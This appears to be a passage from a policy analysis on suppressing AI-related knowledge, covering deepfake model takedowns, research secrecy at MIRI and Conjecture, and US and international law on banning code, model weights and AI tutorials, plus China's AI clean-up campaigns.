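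Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Users had started saving the models before they disappeared. In July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face.

That is about one in seven of the 35,000 in *Deepfakes on Demand*. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods, and 404 Media looked only about two months after the ban. Users probably saved the most popular models first, so the surviving models may account for much more than a seventh of past downloads. The ban may have helped private individuals more than celebrities, because few strangers would have bothered to save a model of someone unknown.

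The ban could not retrieve files that had already been downloaded 15 million times, and it did little to stop anyone willing to spend 15 minutes making a new model. But it closed the main catalogue, a large library with previews and ratings where people could look up models of a particular woman. They then had to find an archived copy or collect photographs and train a model themselves. Some people who would have clicked on a ready-made model will not do that, but there is no way to tell how many from the download counts before the ban.

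### Researchers who chose secrecy

When research is kept private from the start, there are no public copies to remove. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless someone made a specific case for releasing it. It feared that some results might speed up the development of powerful AI, and it wanted its staff to be able to pursue an idea without first deciding whether they could safely share it.

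The work apparently did not leak. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed. Secrecy may have contributed, since outside researchers could not point out mistakes or suggest improvements, but much published alignment research has also made little progress. Outsiders cannot tell whether the policy withheld anything dangerous or only shielded weak ideas from criticism, because they have not seen the work.

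Conjecture, a London company that worked on alignment, published a more detailed policy in July 2022 that classed projects as public, private or secret. Staff could discuss a private project within an approved group, and a secret one only with named individuals. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2. He then helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released open-weight alternatives to OpenAI's GPT-3, so he had seen how quickly a withheld model could attract imitators.

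Conjecture's policy allowed for colleagues' need to talk to each other, which a general rule of silence does not. But it made it harder for people on separate projects to help one another, even inside a small company. As with MIRI, there is no public record of what Conjecture withheld under the policy.

### Whether companies publish less

The leading AI companies have much more to withhold than MIRI or Conjecture, and they do so mainly because of competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could delay strategically important work on generative AI by six months. DeepMind's researchers had published the transformer's successors and much other work that rivals used, so even partial restrictions on its publishing would affect the rest of the field.

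Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers revised many of the questions between the two editions, so part of the drop may come from harder questions. The index also covers topics such as data sources and a model's effects on its users, which are of little use to a rival that wants to copy a method.

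Both pieces of evidence suggest that companies have become more secretive, but neither measures how much useful research they hold back. The Claude Code leak gave outsiders a rare look at one company's unreleased work in 2026. It exposed dozens of features that appeared to be complete, which anyone judging Anthropic's progress by its released products would have missed. Some were probably experiments that would never have been released, since Cherny told users that the company tries many ideas and drops most of them. The leak also revealed nothing about Anthropic's training methods, which the company has more reason to protect.

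Company secrecy can slow competitors, though perhaps not for long. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users and disclosed little about the training, partly to protect its lead. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on the method.

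OpenAI had made DeepSeek's task easier by announcing that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model improved when it had longer to think. Other developers then knew which approach to try, as Bostrom's account of idea hazards would predict. A company that wants customers can hardly avoid giving such clues, because it has to show them what a new model can do. A government laboratory with no customers could keep even the existence of a result secret.

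A six-month delay like the one reported at DeepMind could still matter if every leading company adopted it. Algorithms have historically improved by a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.7 in six months, so outsiders limited to older methods would need about 1.7 times as much computation to match the companies. DeepSeek's decision to publish shows that such a shared delay would be hard to maintain, since one company with good methods and a reason to share them could end it.

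### Secrets that hold

Most of these cases come from news reports, and reporters rarely hear about secrets that nobody leaks. They also tend to cover material that is already popular, which is what people copy most. If a student deletes a little-known repository that nobody has saved, the code disappears and no reporter covers it. The speed at which copies of LLaMA and Claude Code spread is therefore a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary paper or program.

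GitHub's records of ordinary takedowns are less selective. In 2024, GitHub processed more than 2,000 takedown notices affecting 31,151 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Users contested, or copyright owners retracted, only 41 of the notices, about 2%. Most of the removed repositories therefore stayed down on GitHub, and hardly any made the news.

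The low rate of challenges doesn't mean that the other notices were justified, since some users may not know that they can object, or may fear a lawsuit. The records show that a takedown usually removes a repository from the host that receives the notice, but they don't show whether the same material survived on another site. Much of the material had nothing to do with AI.

Older secrets are easier to study because governments eventually declassify some of them. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ told its American counterpart but not the public. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, and it became one of the foundations of internet security. GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's work until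 1997, but its 24 years of secrecy had delayed public knowledge of the method by only about four years.

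## What courts and statutes say about banning technical publications and code

GCHQ could keep Clifford Cocks's invention secret because he worked there. A government needs a law to silence people it does not employ, and in the United States that law must comply with the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. American law has effects far beyond the country's borders because GitHub, Hugging Face and most of the leading AI companies are based there.

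### Nuclear data and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, creates a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone produces it, whereas most classified information becomes secret only when an official decides it should. On the government's reading, this includes the work of a private citizen who has no security clearance and has seen only public documents. Anyone who passes on such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation commits a crime.

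In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Act as a possible model for AI, but find that no current statute gives any agency the power to classify AI research. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, because courts now expect clear authorisation before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance.

An agency with that power would also struggle to keep its rules up to date. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before the agency proposes it and another 90 before the agency adopts it, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. These steps can take 240 days in total, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about half in that time. Mark and Scher recommend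 that Congress exempt the agency from most of these steps.

Physicists kept nuclear research secret before any law required them to. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. Withholding the graphite paper may therefore have mattered a great deal, though only because the Germans also made a mistake.

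The scarcity of uranium and plutonium, without which nobody can build a bomb, also made nuclear secrecy more effective. Mark and Scher concede that the material needed for AI may be widely available, so an AI secrecy law would have to do more on its own. Secrecy laws are also awkward to enforce in court, because a trial can force the government to confirm or reveal further secrets. Prosecutors have seldom charged leakers under the Atomic Energy Act, even when the leaked documents contained Restricted Data.

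The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 succeeded the wartime orders that Gross studied, and it applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent. Thousands of secrecy orders are in force; each lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly violates an order risks up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation for their losses.

Inventors have sometimes gotten secrecy orders withdrawn by publicizing them. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had designed. He and his university protested, and the government withdrew the order within a few months, so no court had to decide whether it was constitutional.

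### The hydrogen bomb article

The "born secret" rule came before a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had spent months visiting nuclear weapons plants, interviewing people who worked on the weapons and reading public documents. He wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb kept citizens out of debates about nuclear policy without protecting much. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article, "The H-Bomb Secret: To Know How Is to Ask Why". The Department of Energy saw a draft, concluded that it contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

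Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and replaced that order with a preliminary injunction later in the month, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* gives the article's length as 3,350 words. The disputed part was the basic secret, which expert witnesses said took up eleven lines, in an affidavit that the defendant magazine reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Those lines explained that the bomb has separate stages, that the first stage compresses the second, and that radiation carries the energy between them. Experts for both sides agreed that Morland had got these ideas right, according to EBSCO. Government witnesses thought the article could help other countries build the weapon, while defence witnesses said scientists already knew all of this from public sources.

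Warren had to apply a strict rule against prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had held that such orders are almost always unconstitutional, with narrow exceptions such as an order against publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

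Warren found that the article met even this test. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might save a medium-sized country some time. He also compared a wrong ruling against the magazine, which would seriously infringe its rights, with a wrong ruling against the government, which could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". People who fear superintelligence often reason the same way. This reasoning is weak because it pays little attention to probability. If a judge considers only the worst outcome, the government can justify a ban by describing a sufficiently terrible one, even if the publication would hardly make it more likely.

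The injunction bound *The Progressive* and people acting with it, but other people soon found the same material. A researcher working for the defence found a report with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the three ideas were already public, but he refused. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against one of these newspapers, a student paper in California, but another, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September.

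The government dropped its case the next day. An appeals court had just heard arguments, but it dismissed the case without a ruling because nothing was left to protect. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts.

Warren's opinion is therefore a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no other court has to follow it. No appeals court has decided whether the government can treat a private person's own work as born secret. The injunction held for six months against a magazine with a known address and editors who obeyed the law. There is no evidence that any country later used the article to help build a hydrogen bomb, although a government that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

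### Encryption code

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a licence, and posting the code online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper about it. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint.

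In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The decision depended partly on the kind of code he had written. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, and software translates it into object code, the form that a computer runs. The court held that source code, as cryptographers used it, was expression, because they relied on it to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because the scheme gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection.

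The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein*, which people still cite as the case that made code speech, has no binding force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the new rules. The Ninth Circuit also expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, as the Third Circuit noted when it reviewed the encryption cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling about files for 3D-printed guns. People misremember this point, and Mark and Scher, for example, write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code.

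*Junger v. Daley* is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court added that the government may regulate what code does if the law passes intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden much more speech than necessary. The export rules Junger challenged had changed by then, so the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether they passed that test. The opinion still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

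In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit ruled against Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine, *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court agreed that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer communicates with another. But it upheld an order against Corley under the DMCA, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc and not the ideas in it. The order also barred him from linking to other sites that offered DeCSS. *Corley* remains good law in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and its approval of the ban on links could help a government that wanted to restrict what search engines or forums link to. DeCSS stayed available despite the order because other people had already copied it widely, with some printing it on T-shirts.

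By then the government had given up most of its controls on published encryption. The old rules did not require a licence for a printed book of source code, so the makers of PGP, an encryption program, legally exported its code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the thousands of pages and rebuilt the software. In January 2000 the government let people post publicly available encryption source code if they notified officials. In 2021 it dropped the notice requirement for most such code, keeping it for unusual forms of encryption. Lawsuits such as *Bernstein*, lobbying by software companies and the spread of foreign encryption all contributed to the loosening of controls.

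### Code that makes a gun

A later dispute produced a less protective test. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company argued that all computer code is protected speech.

The Third Circuit rejected that argument in February 2026. The court observed that robbing a bank would be an instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a right to do it. Code with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether particular code is speech, a court must consider its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained how its files worked or what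 ideas they expressed, even after the trial judge invited it to add those details.

The decision does not settle whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the decision may even have improved technology companies' chances of protecting code they can show to be expressive. But it requires the publisher to prove that code is expressive, whereas the Sixth Circuit assumes that source code is. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the difference. New Jersey filed its reply on 25 November, and as of early December the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to take the case.

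### Instructions that help people commit crimes

A written explanation of how to make a gun would raise a different problem, because it is clearly meant for people to read. The best-known limit on punishing dangerous speech comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader for a rally speech that threatened "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that a state can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

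The *Brandenburg* test suits a speech to an angry crowd better than a technical manual. A bomb-making guide may contain no call to action, and a reader may use it ten years later. If the test applied to every such guide, the government could almost never act against one.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment does not excuse someone who intentionally helps a criminal through words. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed much of its advice when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland on behalf of the woman's former husband. The victims' families sued Paladin. The Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling, and in 1999 Paladin settled and agreed to stop selling the book, though copies of the text continued to circulate online.

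*Rice* is easy to overstate because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the appeal, that it meant the book to help murderers, and few other publishers will admit that. The families also sued for damages after a crime, rather than asking the court to censor a book before anyone used it.

A 1999 law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), similarly requires intent or knowledge. It prohibits teaching or distributing instructions for making bombs or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that they be used to further a federal crime of violence, or giving them to a particular person knowing that the person plans such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2003 Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, was sentenced to a year in prison after pleading guilty to distributing a bomb-making guide that someone else had written and he hosted on his website. The law can therefore apply to hosts, but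 a chemistry lecturer who explains the same reactions to students without such intent or knowledge commits no offence.

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that intent is a poor test for whether to protect material available to everyone, because a manual is equally useful to a criminal whatever its author intended. Juries would also have to guess what authors were thinking, and might judge unpopular ones more harshly. He proposed protecting speech that helps criminals except in three situations: when the speaker tells a few people he knows are likely criminals, when the information has almost no lawful use, or when the potential harm is extraordinary, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

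Volokh's approach would protect a general course on training language models, because nearly everyone who takes it has a lawful purpose. A guide to making sexual deepfakes of a classmate might fall under the second exception, but only if a court ignored the ordinary image-training steps that make up most of it. A method for building superintelligence would fall under the third if a court accepted that the danger was real, which people dispute.

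### Export controls on published AI material

Export rules can restrict technical knowledge without banning domestic publication, but US rules have long exempted anything already public. Under the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified technology and software count as "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. This includes papers on open websites, books in libraries and talks at open conferences. An American researcher therefore needs no export licence to post a paper on transformers online, where a Chinese student can read it. Separate provisions exempt most university research that the researchers intend to publish.

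The Commerce Department can make exceptions to this exemption. Since 2020, it has kept control of certain gun files posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer. It could try the same with AI material, but publishers would challenge the rule under the First Amendment.

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights did not restrict published material. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any destination if the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, did not believe that any model yet met the criteria.

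The exemption for open models also freed some closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model escaped the control if its developer had used less computation than it took to train the most advanced published model, so the threshold rose with each stronger open release. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become free to export. The rule also exempted a closed model built from a published one, as long as the extra training stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. These exemptions made sense for a rule meant to protect secrets, because restricting a weaker closed model would keep little from a country that could download a stronger one. But the rule did not limit the spread of open models themselves.

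The rule never took practical effect. BIS (2025) had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of it, but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally rescinded it and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule covers chips and the use of computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres, wherever they are located, that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

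At the end of 2026, US export law had no category for model weights, and published weights remained exempt. The government still had considerable power over closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, most of the world lost access to Fable for about three weeks, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions. A similar letter would do little to restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

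In July the Trump administration discussed going further by limiting open-weight models, and the industry wrote its open letter in response. Masnick reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late, leaving Anthropic as the main holdout among the leading companies. The November rule did not include such limits.

### Whether model weights are speech

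If the government restricted the release of open-weight models, a court would first have to decide whether the First Amendment applies to model weights, which are files of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally does not, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights or can read them. Leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power to begin to interpret the weights of one medium-sized model.

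Mark and Scher make the same distinction within a single AI project. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in a readable language, discuss them and teach them at universities. The argument for protecting a finished model's parameters is weaker, because nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one. On this view, a government could more easily ban the release of a finished model than the paper that explains how to make it. That suits people who worry about misuse but not those who want to slow research.

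However, the fact that people can't read a file does not settle the question. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital music file either, yet a law against distributing protest songs in that format would plainly restrict speech. Rozenshtein's side can answer that a music file reproduces a song somebody composed, while a model produces text nobody has written yet. Video games are harder to distinguish from models, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects them even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. But a game's designers write its dialogue and draw its scenes, so they control the result much more than an AI developer does.

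Unlike Rozenshtein, Paradis (2024) regards large language models as pure speech and argues that laws restricting them should face the most demanding test. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on two established rights: the right of Americans to receive ideas from any source, and the right to editorial control, which developers exercise when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave. The second draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) compares AI programs to cameras and voice recorders, which the law protects because people use them to create speech.

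The right to receive ideas could matter a great deal for Chinese open-weight models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, even though the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher reply that a listener cannot turn a noise into speech, any more than hearing a tree fall makes the sound a statement. This reply is weaker when people use a model to write letters and articles, because Mark and Scher accept that such writing is the user's protected speech.

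Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because they do not come from a speaker with rights. But he thinks models deserve some protection as tools that, like loudspeakers, help people speak and listen. Under this view, a court would probably apply something like intermediate scrutiny. A well-drafted safety law could pass that test, but a blanket ban on open models might not.

Under the Third Circuit's approach, whether weights count as speech would depend on why they were released. A company that uploads weights only so that customers can run a chatbot would struggle to show an expressive purpose. A university group that publishes a small model with a paper, so that others can study how it works internally, would have a much better case. The law's purpose also matters. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a state's limits on selling pharmacy records,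 even assuming the records were a mere commodity, because the state wanted to suppress a message it disliked. A ban on models that produce criticism of the government would almost certainly fail whether or not weights are speech.

Courts give the government more room, within limits, to restrict speech on national security grounds. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court relied mainly on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning is hard to apply to a downloaded model, which can run on a computer with no internet connection.

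No appeals court has ruled on model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers their status unclear but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is sound advice for a legislature, because protections such as short deadlines and quick access to a judge would burden the government little, and without them a court that decided weights were speech could strike down the whole system.

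### A law against tutorials

Weights are a hard case because so few people can learn anything by looking at them, but tutorials are a much easier one. Suppose Congress required websites to remove any tutorial on training language models within 48 hours of a notice from a federal agency, and to keep it from reappearing.

The First Amendment would apply to a tutorial even under the Third Circuit's stricter test. In its gun-file ruling, the court contrasted aeronautical charts, which a pilot uses like a compass, with a book about mushrooms, which conveys thought and expression. A tutorial is much closer to the book, and any code in it also explains the method to a reader.

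The author would probably begin by calling the law a prior restraint, because the agency's notice would take effect before any judge had ruled and the site would have to block future copies. The government could reply that the tutorial is already online, so an order to remove it comes after publication. But in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a state commission's notices to book distributors as an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, although the books were already on sale and the commission had no power to ban them. Mark and Scher, whose paper favours restrictions, conclude that even classifying new AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and it would be very unlikely to succeed because a beginner's tutorial is so far from a dangerous system.

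Congress could avoid this objection by dropping the notices and punishing authors after a trial. The law would still be content-based, because whether it applied to a web page would depend on the page's subject. A tutorial on training a language model would be illegal, but one on designing a bridge would not. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the government would have to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

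Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but the law would fail strict scrutiny on either of two grounds. First, the government would struggle to show that removing tutorials helps prevent a catastrophe, since the same lessons are available in many other places and frontier researchers do not depend on beginners' guides. Second, it would have to explain why it could not regulate large training runs or advanced chips instead, which would restrict much less speech and address the danger more directly.

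A challenger could also attack the law as overbroad. Courts can strike down a whole statute if it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. This law would cover university lectures, guides for hospital researchers and a schoolteacher's demonstration with a very small model. Vagueness would be another problem. New Jersey's gun law survived a vagueness challenge because it specified a particular kind of digital file and a single function, programming a printer to make a gun or its parts. The line between a blog post about neural networks and a tutorial on training language models is much less clear.

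### The test in international law

Many countries permit more censorship than the First Amendment does, but more than 170 have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this freedom only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance, explained in 2011 how to apply these conditions.

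Legality requires a public rule that is precise enough for people to follow and does not leave officials free to censor what they like. A statute that clearly defined the banned tutorials could meet this condition. A statute that let an agency change the definition as technology advanced might not, but a fixed definition would soon be out of date.

To show necessity, the government must name a legitimate aim and demonstrate a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat. National security is a legitimate aim, but the government would have to show that these particular tutorials are connected to a specific threat to it. It would face much the same gap in the evidence as in an American court.

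To be proportionate, a restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its aim, and its harm to expression must not be excessive compared with the interest it protects. A rule that stops millions of people from learning a common skill in order to hinder a very small number of dangerous projects would almost certainly fail this test. A narrow rule against explaining how to disable a particular safeguard would be more likely to pass.

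These tests are flexible enough that a government could defend a restriction American courts would reject. They are also harder to enforce. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles do not create rights that people can claim directly in US courts. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. Article 19 would therefore put little legal pressure on the two countries that would lead the agreement in the MIRI draft.

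### How such a law might survive

The government's best precedent for defending a ban would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the government lists as a terrorist organisation, how to pursue its aims peacefully through international law. Federal law made that training a crime. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted speech because of its content, but upheld it. The Court deferred to the government's judgement that even peaceful training could free resources for violence, and did not require proof that these lessons would lead to an attack.

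The lawyer could then argue that superintelligence might kill everyone, that nobody can take back knowledge once it has spread, and that judges who wait for an immediate threat will always act too late. If an international agreement already limited chips and training runs, the government could say it had tried the less restrictive measures and that small secret projects were the remaining danger. People with no experience would need a way to learn before they could join such a project. The law would still let everyone discuss AI policy, criticise the government and describe in general terms what language models do. Warren's opinion in the *Progressive* case would support giving great weight to an irreversible disaster.

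This argument has some force, but it does not fit tutorials well. The Supreme Court stressed in *Humanitarian Law Project* that the law covered only training coordinated with listed foreign groups and left people free to speak independently. A public tutorial is independent speech, and almost all of its readers are harmless. Warren believed that his injunction protected a secret, and it ended when newspapers showed that it did not. The methods in an ordinary language-model tutorial have been public for years.

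The same argument would be much stronger for a new method that only a few laboratories knew. Congress could restrict publication of methods that sharply reduce the computation needed for the most capable systems, require the agency to go to court within days, and make the government prove that each method is dangerous. A court might uphold an order blocking publication if credible experts agreed that the method was dangerous and nobody had published it yet. The government would still need that proof if it signed a treaty, because the Supreme Court has held since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override individuals' constitutional rights.

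## Government action against tutorials and search results for AI abuse

Some governments have acted against instructions for specific abuses of AI, such as cloning a stranger's voice or making fake sexual images. A law against every tutorial on training language models would be much broader and would mostly restrict harmless teaching. China's internet regulator has told platforms to remove instructions for such abuses. In the United States, attorneys general have asked search companies to stop directing people to them, and the British Parliament has passed a law that will make it a crime to possess some of them.

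### China's campaigns against illegal AI tutorials

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs short clean-up campaigns called Qinglang, or "Clear and Bright". During each campaign, its provincial offices press online platforms to remove certain kinds of content, and the CAC then publishes totals. On 30 April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI.

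*China Launches Special Campaign*, a US law firm's translation of the plan, lists six problems for the first phase. The first was illegal AI products, which included fake-nude apps, tools that copy a person's face or voice without consent, and services their makers had not registered with the government. The second was tutorials on using illegal products to swap faces in videos or alter voices, along with the sale and promotion of those products. The other four concerned companies that provide AI or host its output: careless handling of training data, weak security, missing labels on AI-generated content, and poor safeguards in fields such as medicine and finance.

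The second phase dealt mainly with how people used AI. Its seven categories were rumours, other false information, pornographic and vulgar content, impersonation, networks of fake accounts, illegal AI services and harm to minors. Courses appeared again, as one item under illegal AI services.

The CAC announced its first results on 20 June. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 items of content and 3,700 accounts. These totals combine tutorials with fake nudes, unlabelled videos and the campaign's other targets. The closest figure for tutorials is from the social network Weibo, which processed about 4,800 items in a category that covered both tutorials and illegal goods. That is 0.5% of the 960,000 items, but other platforms may have removed tutorials too,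 so the overall share is unknown.

Officials in different places also seem to have counted different things. Platforms in Zhejiang province reported blocking or removing 25.5 million items, more than 26 times the national total, probably because their figure included users' queries. Shanghai's regulator had reported more than 820,000 illegal posts and about 2,700 AI agents by 12 June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the CAC counted posts in the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the country's removals.

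Jiang writes that the authorities "handled" the 3,700 accounts, which could mean anything from a warning to a permanent ban, but Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that the authorities shut them down.

The CAC started another AI campaign on 30 April 2026, this one lasting four months. Its targets included disinformation, violations of minors' rights, distorted versions of classic works and low-grade AI content that the regulator calls "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Officials also checked whether developers had registered their models. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* gives the results of the first phase, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives those of the second. The figures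 in the table are minimums.

| Campaign | AI products, sites and apps | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) lists the totals for the two 2026 phases separately, so the second phase's totals do not appear to include the first's.

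Tutorials were less prominent in 2026. Xinhua's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026) lists the types of case that the CAC publicised in September, and tutorials are not among them. In the first phase, the authorities removed more than 1,300 product listings and nine open-source datasets. Of these results, the datasets are the closest to AI research material, but Global Times does not explain what was wrong with them.

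The first phase of 2026 produced about six times as many removals as the first phase of 2025. People may have misused AI more, platforms may have searched harder, or officials may have counted more kinds of content. The totals don't measure how much harm the removals prevented. A tutorial that nobody had read counts as much as one with a million views, and one that its author uploads again may count twice. To estimate the effect on victims, the CAC would need to know how many people suffered fraud or fake nudes before and after the removals, and it has published no such figures with these totals.

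#### Guides to ChatGPT

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, looked at what platforms had removed during the 2025 campaign. The regulator's offices gave no specific examples, but some companies did. The search company Baidu cited an account that taught people to generate pictures of "Chinese-style beauties" to attract followers. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, removed fake-nude apps and unlabelled AI videos. It also appeared to have removed videos explaining how to use ChatGPT, which is unavailable in mainland China.

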